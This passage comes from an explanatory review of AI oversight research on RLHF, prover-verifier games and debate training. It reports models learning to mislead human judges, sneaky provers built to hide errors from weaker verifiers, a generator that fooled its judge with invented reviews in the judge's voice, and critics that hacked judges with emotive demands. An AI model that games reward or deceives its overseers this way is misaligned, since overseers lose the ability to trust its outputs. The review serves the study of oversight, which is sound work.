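| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that with the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. In that setting, the chance that a judge would reject a wrong answer dropped from 53% to 30%.

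The programs also became harder to read. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so judges relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs had become good at passing. In one pair of faulty programs, the one written before training passed 58% of the full test set but failed the judge's first test. The one written after training passed only 27% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote.

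This paper became a standard citation for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but part of its evidence has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training program had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

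Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they brought back the problems with missing text and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore seems fragile, and missing text alone does not explain it.

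The original team defended the limits on information as realistic, since people often cannot read a long source before judging an answer. That is true of many judges, but it is not a reason for the generator to lack the source too. If the generator usually cannot work out the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, persuasion is almost the only way to earn more reward, and the experiment is weak evidence about what training does when the model could also earn reward by improving its answers. In the corrected version the model could do either, and it became more accurate.

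The correction covers only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code. Wen and colleagues report that when they used true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. So at least some of the set-up left room for honest improvement, and the models missed it partly because of the flawed reward.

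### Failing whatever cannot be checked

An obvious remedy is to fail any answer that the judge cannot check. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic describes a demanding version for debate, in which a human should fully understand why an answer is correct by the end of the process if people are going to rely on it.

For this to work, an uncheckable answer must score as low as a wrong one. Suppose an answer that passes scores 1, one that fails scores 0, and one the judge cannot follow scores v. If a clear version of the generator's answer would pass with probability p, an obscure version has a higher expected score whenever p is less than v, which cannot happen when v = 0. Setting v = 0.5, as an undecided judge might, rewards the generator for obscuring every answer that has less than an even chance of passing.

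A rule that fails any output the judge cannot understand also rejects correct work that is inherently hard to follow. Suppose that in a drug trial many of the sickest patients on the placebo dropped out before the end. A correct analysis has to adjust for this with a statistical method the judge does not understand, so it fails. A simple comparison of the patients who stayed is wrong but easy to follow, so it passes unless a critic can explain the problem with the dropouts.

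Barnes and Christiano's physics debates had the same problem, because a rule strict enough to reject the dishonest arguments would have rejected honest ones too. Such a rule rejects less correct work the more often difficult correct answers have simpler versions that the generator could learn to write.

The rule also gives critics an easy way to win. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of complaints that an answer is impossible to follow, and the critic can find and demonstrate a real flaw in only 40% of answers. A critic rewarded for defeating the generator will learn to make that complaint every time. The generator's average reward is then 0.3 whatever it writes, so training no longer favors clear answers over obscure ones.

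The model has an incentive to write clearly only if the judge accepts complaints of confusion much more often for obscure answers than for clear ones. Requiring the critic to point to a specific gap helps, because a clear answer has fewer gaps. Developers can also test the judge beforehand by having critics claim to be confused by answers that other readers of similar ability have already understood. If the judge accepts many of these complaints, it is not ready to apply the rule.

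### How to tell better work from opaque work

Telling better work from opaque work requires evidence from outside the training process. The most direct evidence is ground truth withheld from training, which Kenton and colleagues used to measure reward hacking. If approval rises but accuracy does not, the outputs have become more convincing without becoming better.

The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts is harder to interpret. Training may eliminate the obvious errors first, leaving subtler ones, so the share can rise even if the generator writes as clearly as before. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating the share only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Checking outputs against withheld answers is also impossible for tasks without a known answer, and it misses faulty reasoning that reaches a correct conclusion.

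Planted flaws can test the reasoning as well. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or recorded what was wrong with it. Some flaws were models' own mistakes, while people or models wrote others on purpose. The researchers asked models whether a solution was flawed and, if so, where or why.

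On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. The best model on these questions identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. When o3 could compare a flawed solution with a correct one, it agreed with the experts about the first error 79% of the time, so models were missing some errors they could find with more help. On medical questions, the best model identified the flaw 80% of the time, compared with 34% for a single clinician.

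The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained the error in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. Checking verdicts against withheld answers would catch none of these errors, because each verdict was correct. The low human score may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as the main error. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current critics would probably do better.

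To measure opacity itself, developers could insert the same flaws into outputs from before and after training and check whether critics find fewer of them in the later outputs. This would show whether the new style hides errors in general. The test could miss errors that developed together with the style, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the flaws in their study may differ from those that a deceptive or debate-trained model would produce.

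A stronger critic that plays no part in training can look for such errors directly. Chen and colleagues, for example, used a small Llama model as the judge in training and GPT-4o to evaluate the result. If the outside critic finds flaws that the training critic no longer reports, the generator has probably learned to get past the training critic. The method cannot reveal flaws that both critics miss, and there may be no stronger critic to use. The outside critic also stops being independent if developers keep choosing the training run it rates highest.

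Even an independent evaluator adds uncertainty. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of judge, the source of evidence and the formula for completeness each changed the results more than any of the five training methods did. The usual accuracy scores also gave credit for irrelevant claims, and excluding those claims lowered accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. A small improvement in such a score may therefore reflect how the evaluation was done more than the quality of the outputs.

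The time people take to check an output can be a misleading measure of its opacity. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, average checking time rose only from 540 to 558 seconds, while the judges' error rate rose from 31% to 46%. The ten-minute limit left little room for an increase, and in the reading task people used all three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Without a limit, a convincing error might reduce checking time, because people stop once they feel sure. An output may also take longer to check because it has more substance. Developers can learn more by measuring how long people take to reach a correct verdict on outputs of similar difficulty.

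A reader also may not be able to tell which steps in a model's readable reasoning affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish the solution 50 times from that point, and measured how often it reached its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed this probability by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two similar sentences saying it might have made a mistake earlier. The first made no difference to the probability, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

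About 2% of steps were consequential in the main tests. Du and colleagues asked language models to find these steps from the text and scored their rankings on a scale where guessing earns about 0.02. Noise in the data limits a perfect reader to roughly 0.6. Critics trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers and 0.07 to 0.10 on those with correct answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that critics ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in the wrong solutions and 8% to 16% in the correct ones. Part of this difference may be superficial, since the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

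These results come from small models solving mathematics problems, and they measure how much a step influences the model, not whether the step is correct. A step can be essential to a proof and still have no measured influence, because the model would have reached the same answer without it. A critic that can check only some of the steps therefore could not rely on influence to choose them, even if it could infer that influence perfectly from the text.

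## Games that reward answers a weaker model can check

Developers can reward clarity during training instead of looking for opacity afterward. Prover-verifier games do this by rewarding a strong prover for solutions that a much weaker verifier accepts, which encourages solutions that the verifier can follow. But the prover earns the same reward for a wrong solution that fools the verifier, so most of the work on these games has gone into making that strategy fail.

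### Why the verifier commits first

In the original game by Anil and colleagues, which used yes-or-no questions, the prover always argues for "yes", so the two players cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. The goal is a verifier with two properties that come from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that whenever the true answer is yes, the prover has some message that convinces the verifier. Soundness means that whenever the true answer is no, no message convinces it. Let f(q) be the true answer to question q, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let V(q, m) be the verifier's answer after reading message m. Then

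completeness: if f(q) = 1, then V(q, m) = 1 for at least one message m

soundness: if f(q) = 0, then V(q, m) = 0 for every message m

A verifier that always answers yes is complete, and one that always answers no is sound, so neither property is worth much alone.

Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on who chooses a strategy first. Suppose the prover does, and half the questions have the answer yes. The verifier then adapts to how informative the prover's messages are. The prover's loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the verifier gives to yes. If the messages are uninformative, the verifier gives yes a probability of 50% on every question, and the prover's loss is 0.69. If they are informative, the verifier might give yes 90% when the answer is yes and 10% when it is no, and the prover's average loss is 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending uninformative messages.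 Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

The incentives change in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower responds. If the verifier leads, it can commit to answering yes only when it can confirm the prover's evidence itself. The prover's best response is then to send real evidence if there is any, and nothing it sends will work otherwise. The verifier can predict this, so it has an incentive to choose the rule.

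The verifier also has to commit to its strategy before it sees the question. A verifier that already knew the answer was yes could adopt the rule "always say yes", which would be right for that question but useless for any other. If both players choose at the same time, a good protocol is stable, but so is a bad one in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover has no reason to send anything useful. Of the eight possible orderings of prover, verifier and question, Anil and colleagues found only two in which every equilibrium is complete and sound, and the verifier moves first in both.

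In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels. It could examine only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for the location. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates when the colour was the one it was arguing for. Otherwise, it sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

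The verifier might have learned to recognise some accidental habit in the prover's messages, so high accuracy during training would not have shown that it was sound. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover, and then the messages themselves, to make it answer yes. At least 99% of its yes answers were still right. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero on the same test, which suggests that learning only from honest explanations may leave a verifier unable to detect dishonest ones.

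The theorem behind the game assumes that the prover always sends the same message for the same question, and it also restricts the verifier's strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that without these restrictions an equilibrium need not be a valid protocol, and vice versa. They restored the link with a game in which the players exchange several messages and each player is scored on its worst case instead of its average. In principle, a single message limits the verifier to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof, while a longer exchange can let it settle problems in PSPACE, as debate can.

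In a test on computer programs, half of which had a subtle inserted bug, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The multi-message games improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that advantage probably came from a weak baseline, because changing the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

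In the game by Kirchner and colleagues, the prover has to find the answer to a mathematics problem as well as defend it. Let C(q, a) be 1 if solution a reaches the right answer to problem q and 0 if it does not, and let h(q) be the helpful prover's solution. Their version of the two properties is

completeness: C(q, h(q)) = 1 and V(q, h(q)) = 1 for every problem q

soundness: if C(q, a) = 0, then V(q, a) = 0 for every solution a that a prover of the same kind could write

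No neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so the researchers aimed for a helpful prover that was usually right and a verifier that accepted most of that prover's correct solutions and resisted a limited number of attacks.

They used models from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went in rounds:

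1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong ones, learning to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. Its prompt assigns it one of two roles at random, helpful or sneaky.
3. Solutions from both roles join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins. Both models restart from their original parameters, so only the data change.

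The reward combines the verifier's score with the known answer. Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and their scores, after subtracting the group's average, are 2, 1, 0 and −3. The last two score no better than average, so each earns −1 even if it is correct, which gives the prover a strong incentive to write clearly. The first earns 2 if it is correct and −2 if it is not, and the second earns 1 or −1. For a sneaky prover, the signs for the top two are reversed, so it gains from a convincing solution only if the answer is wrong.

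A simpler reward was equal to the verifier's score if the solution suited the role, and to a fixed penalty otherwise. It worked less well, and the researchers suspected that the two roles had developed different styles. A verifier can then score well by recognising the sneaky style, without learning to find mistakes. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. With the first reward, it told the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. With the simpler reward, the roles stayed easy to distinguish throughout.

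The sneaky prover's errors became subtler as the verifier improved. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover reasoned correctly until the last line, where it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and got 75 for the father, an error that a reader can catch only by checking the solution against the problem.

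When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the provers it trained wrote accurate solutions that were hard to read. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They had not tuned these runs carefully, so the limits on verifier size may not be exact.

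### What people could judge in 45 seconds

A small verifier only stands in for the human reader, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people benefited. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover with reinforcement learning for correct answers alone. Its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The contractors took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as on less heavily optimised ones. They worked under a strict time limit, so some of those errors might have been due to the solutions' length and disappeared with more time.

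Over the rounds of the game, the contractors became more accurate and faster. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. So training the prover to be clear to a small model also made its solutions clearer to people, even though the reward included no human judgments of clarity.

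These results cover the helpful prover's honest mistakes. The only evidence on deliberate deception is an earlier pilot with ten contractors, who became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the trend. Still, a decline would not be surprising, because the verifier gets new training after each round of tricks and the people do not. The game can therefore make the verifier more robust while making the prover better at misleading humans.

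Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such games train a powerful model, at least in part, to deceive a weaker one, and that this skill could be used to deceive people. Kirchner and colleagues use a single model with two prompts for the helpful and sneaky provers, so anyone who deploys it has to rely on the helpful prompt to prevent sneaky behaviour.

### The legibility tax

The game made solutions clearer but less accurate. Its helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

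Their set-up may exaggerate it. The prover had to work out its answer in the same solution that the verifier would read, so it could not explore an untidy idea first and then present the result clearly. The helpful and sneaky roles also shared parameters, which may be why the helpful role's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round.

Later experiments suggest that clarity and accuracy need not conflict. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 reasoning tasks with rewards for correct answers alone. They counted a model's written reasoning as sufficient if another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the same answer when shown the reasoning with and without the original question. Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks and reliably improved only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage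 points. When the researchers added a reward for sufficient reasoning, sufficiency rose and accuracy stayed about the same. The gains remained after they removed any restatements of the question, which a model could have copied into its reasoning to earn the reward.

*Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) even found a gain in accuracy. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at a random point, between 30% and 90% of the way through, and had a smaller model finish it. The first model earned a reward if the smaller one reached the right answer, and this reward counted ten times as much as the one for its own correct answer. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 76.2% after training for correctness alone. On school mathematics, it was 92.0%, compared with 89.4%.

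Neither experiment included a sneaky prover, so they show that a model can learn to explain itself without losing accuracy, but not that its readers can catch its errors. Under Yu and colleagues' measure, a clear argument for a wrong answer counts as sufficient, because the second model's answers only have to match each other. Lee and colleagues rewarded only explanations that led to right answers, much like the cooperative training that left Anil and colleagues' verifier with no defence against misleading arguments. Part of the legibility tax may come from training for soundness, which these methods omit.

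Without such rewards, accurate models vary widely in how much their reasoning helps a weaker one. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial reasoning from 12 open models to much smaller ones and measured how often the smaller models reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but its reasoning was the second least helpful. Kimi-K2-Thinking, at 70% accuracy, had the most helpful reasoning. Overall, more accurate models tended to have less helpful reasoning, but with many exceptions (the correlation was −0.39).

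### One model to solve and another to explain

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested avoiding the tax by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training a second to turn the result into a clear justification. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver for correctness, then fixed its parameters. A translator rewrites the solver's work for the verifier, and it is faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one.

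This required a change to the definition of completeness. In Kirchner and colleagues' version the prover has to be right about everything, which no translator can guarantee if the solver makes mistakes. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when its answer is correct:

completeness: if C(q, t(q)) = 1, then V(q, t(q)) = 1

where t(q) is the translation of the solver's work on problem q. Soundness still requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution. They proved that when the verifier commits first, the equilibria of this game are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

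| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the decoupled game lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, since the prompt gives the translator the answer to copy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less informative. Kim and Lee's reproduction of that game lost almost 35 points, far more than the 20 or so in the original experiment, and it used different models, a different training algorithm and other changes meant to speed it up. They also note that their ordinary prover had no private working space, which may explain much of the gap. A fairer comparison would give a single prover room to think before writing its solution.

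The experiment was small by current standards. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the verifier had 1.5 billion, and all the problems were school mathematics. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so their only evidence that the translations became clearer is sample outputs, which they describe as shorter and better structured.

One of those samples is a reason for caution. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the correct total is 168. Before the game, the faithful translator's solution was wordy but included the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it gave 42 for yesterday, 126 for today and 168 as the answer, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution was almost identical but gave 126 as the answer. Both left out the one step that separates the right answer from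 the wrong one. Anyone can supply that step in a problem this easy, but a similar omission in a difficult proof would make the proof hard to follow. A single sample cannot show how common this was.

#### When the solver is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator keeps those answers, so it has to turn a mistaken calculation into a clear argument for the wrong result. In Kim and Lee's theoretical version of the game, the translator's reward rises with the verifier's score even when the solver's answer is wrong, and they acknowledge in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators are then both trying to trick the verifier. The verifier therefore has to reject a large share of the faithful translator's work as well as everything the sneaky one writes.

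The actual training used a modified reward, meant to discourage the translator from making the solver's errors convincing. When the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above the group's average loses reward in proportion to its score. A translation that scores at or below the average loses a flat 2 points, which is more than the largest possible proportional loss in a group of four, about 1.7. The translator therefore does best when its account of a wrong answer is slightly more convincing than average, and it has little incentive to make the error easy to see.

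How much a user can trust the system then depends on the verifier. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct translations and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would accept about 512 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, so 86% of the accepted answers would be right. If it accepted half of the wrong ones, that share would fall to 70%. Kim and Lee report the accuracy of all the answers together, which would be the same no matter how many errors the verifier caught.

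Separating solving from explaining also means that the explanation need not describe how the solver found its answer. This doesn't matter for checking the answer, because an argument can be sound whoever thought of it. But someone looking for signs of bad intentions in a model's reasoning would still have to read the solver's own work. Kirchner and colleagues saw an advantage in not pressing the solver to make that work presentable, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

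### How the sneaky prover makes opacity costly

In the drug trial example, an opaque wrong answer survived criticism better than a clear correct one. A prover-verifier game with a sneaky prover counters this, because the sneaky prover searches for such answers and the known solutions show that they are wrong. If undefined terms and long chains of adjustments help wrong answers pass in one round, those answers enter the verifier's training data labeled "incorrect", and the verifier gives that style a lower score in the next round. The helpful prover then loses reward for using the style even when its answer is correct, which pushes it away from writing that way.

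The pressure applies only to kinds of opacity that the sneaky prover discovers and the verifier can learn to recognise. It is weaker against an argument that looks the same whether its conclusion is true or false, like the one with a single false claim among a hundred. The theory excludes this case by assuming that a complete and sound way of checking exists.

Kirchner and colleagues also ran the game without roles, rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, which is closer to rewarding answers that a critic cannot fault. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then used its solutions to retrain the verifier. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions. This suggests that the two roles help make solutions clearer to humans, but the evidence is weak because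 the human data came from the same flawed pilot.

### Tasks without known answers

All these games require tasks with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues needed the answers to train the verifier and to decide whether a prover's solution suited its role. The decoupled game also needs them for the solver, and to tell the sneaky translator which answer to avoid. The hardest tasks to supervise have no known answers, so the games would be most valuable if models could learn to write checkable solutions on labelled tasks and keep doing so on unlabelled ones.

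Some of the habits could plausibly carry over to other subjects. Stating each quantity before using it, for example, helps a reader in accounting as much as in school mathematics. The improvement in human judgments is also encouraging, because it shows that clarity for one reader can extend to a very different one. But Kirchner and colleagues trained and tested on a single dataset and did not test transfer to other fields, though they expected that training on a wide range of subjects might help. Lee and colleagues found gains on new sets of problems, but these were mostly in accuracy on other mathematics and are little evidence of whether readers could catch errors.

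Soundness seems less likely to transfer to new subjects than style. A verifier that has learned to notice a wrong multiplier in a word problem has not learned what a misleading drug trial looks like. If the prover keeps its clear style in medicine while the verifier can no longer spot errors, wrong answers could become more convincing. Developers could test for this by training on several labelled subjects, then having people and verifiers judge honest attempts and deliberately wrong solutions in a held-out subject whose answers are also known.

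Developers could use the trained prover on unlabelled tasks as it is, or continue training it on them. Continued training is riskier because, without labels, nobody can correct the verifier when the prover finds a weakness. Kirchner and colleagues' attacks on frozen verifiers suggest how long a verifier might resist on familiar problems. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until it had been through about four rounds of labelled training. One with a hundredth of the compute resisted every attack after the first round, over the 8,000 training steps the researchers tried.

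## What happens when a generator is trained against a critic

When there are no known answers to base rewards on, a generator has to learn from the judge's verdict, with or without a critic's help. In 2026, several teams tested how well this works on problems whose answers they knew but did not use to set rewards.

In earlier debate training, the generator only had to defend an answer it was given. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), cited by Kenton and colleagues, trained models to debate reading questions with two possible answers. The researchers assigned the sides, so a model had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judge became more accurate, but because the debaters did not choose their answers, the training could not show whether debate leads a model to find better ones.

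### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained on half of the problems and kept the other half for validation. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The generator's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

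The researchers compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge voted after reading only the generator's solution. In the other, a program checked the final answer against the correct answer, which gave an approximate upper limit on what the judge-based methods could achieve.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
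| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Replacing the true answers with a judge cost 4.67 percentage points, and adding the critic won back 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

This is the "45% performance gap recovered" that the researchers report. The percentage is less certain than it looks because it relies on only one run with true answers, compared with three pooled runs with the judge alone and four with a critic. If the real peak for true answers were 75.9%, the lower end of the reported interval, the critic would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap.

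The difference after the peak matters more than the two extra points. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. That is valuable on tasks where nobody can tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may have come from slower training. To keep the two-player runs stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if the critic had no effect. A run with the judge alone at the same slower pace would show how much the critic helped.

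### How the generator fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The formula is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects, and FP the wrong answers it accepts.

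Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the correct answers and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. After more training, the answers are no more accurate but sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct answers and 24 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.92, but the MCC drops to 0.29. The judge's accuracy would be a poor measure, since a judge that accepted everything would still be right 70% of the time.

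In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when it had a critic. In the judge-alone runs, the generator's main trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

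In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day while a secretary types from the top. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing any letters that are left. The generator's solution treated letter 9 as always coming next, so it counted only the 128 possible subsets of letters 1 to 7. But letter 9 might already have been typed, or might arrive after some of the other letters were finished, so the correct total is 704. After its solution, the generator wrote an imaginary review in which the critic "can't find flaws" and the judge finds the logic clean. The real judge repeated the mistake and accepted the answer.

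The generator did not develop these habits when it faced a real critic, probably because an imaginary endorsement does little to persuade the judge if an actual opponent speaks next. It still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often objected to skipped steps or unjustified claims, and the judge found these objections convincing. The critic also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes.

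### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic also learned tricks. Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. When Kenton and colleagues instead told the critic to argue against the solution, it ended up behaving the same way. In a post about the work, they describe critiques in bold type and capital letters that demanded a verdict against the generator because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

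In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. This prevented the collapse, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game.

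A word limit can also stop the critic from explaining a complicated error. In one debate, the generator had to minimise an expression. It found a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic objected that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, while the problem requires three. The objection was correct and fitted within 100 words because the error was in a single step. An error that depends on several questionable assumptions might not fit. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on persuasion may also keep out substantive criticism, and that the judge could then miss subtle flaws.

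The ideal critic has been compared to a highly motivated lawyer who makes the strongest possible case. Only the generator's first answer matters after training, so a critic that lies is tolerable as long as the generator improves. The critic replies to a finished solution, while the generator has to prepare for every possible objection. This advantage makes the test strict, but it also helps a critic win with a false objection.

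A critic may find it easier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones than to convince the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics on solutions from a fixed generator. A critic rewarded for classifying the solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising flaws and explaining them, but here the obstacle may be the judge.

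#### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one in which the critic's false objections became a serious problem, but the generator still improved. The concurrent experiment used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as both generator and critic on easier competition problems. One of its judges was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. With this judge, the generator trained in debate was more accurate than one trained with the judge alone, but less accurate than one trained with true answers. With a judge as strong as the generator, there was no clear difference.

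Meanwhile the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the last, leaving no chance for a reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The ranking of the methods is tentative because these results come from a single run of each kind. The critic's behaviour, however, was easy to see in the transcripts.

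A generator can learn from such a judge because training compares its answers with each other. What matters is how much more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one:

average advantage of a correct answer = P(accept | correct) − P(accept | wrong)

In the example of 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives correct answers an advantage of 70 percentage points. After the generator learns to be persuasive, the judge accepts 97% and 80%, and the advantage falls to 17 points. If a harsh critic instead gets the judge to accept only 35 of the correct answers (50%) and 2 of the wrong ones (7%), the judge is right just 63% of the time, compared with 74% when the generator was fooling it. But its verdicts are more useful for training, because correct answers now have an advantage of 43 points.

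Training a generator against a critic works only while false objections are less effective against correct answers than real objections are against wrong ones. The generator learns nothing if the critic defeats every answer. If a style protects wrong answers from harsh criticism better than it protects correct ones, training will favour that style. Some mistakes by the critic are therefore tolerable, but developers without ground truth would have trouble telling when there were too many.

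Kenton and colleagues think the other team's generator had little left to learn, because it could solve most of the problems before the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. They used harder problems themselves and trained all of the model's parameters. They also limited the length of critiques, which may be just as important. They expect critics to hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

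### Weaker judges and a chance to reply

A judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems does not depend entirely on the debate. To test one that does, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Reward hacking began sooner with this weakened judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the normal judge had achieved with only a critic. Preliminary runs showed no benefit from a reply for the normal judge.

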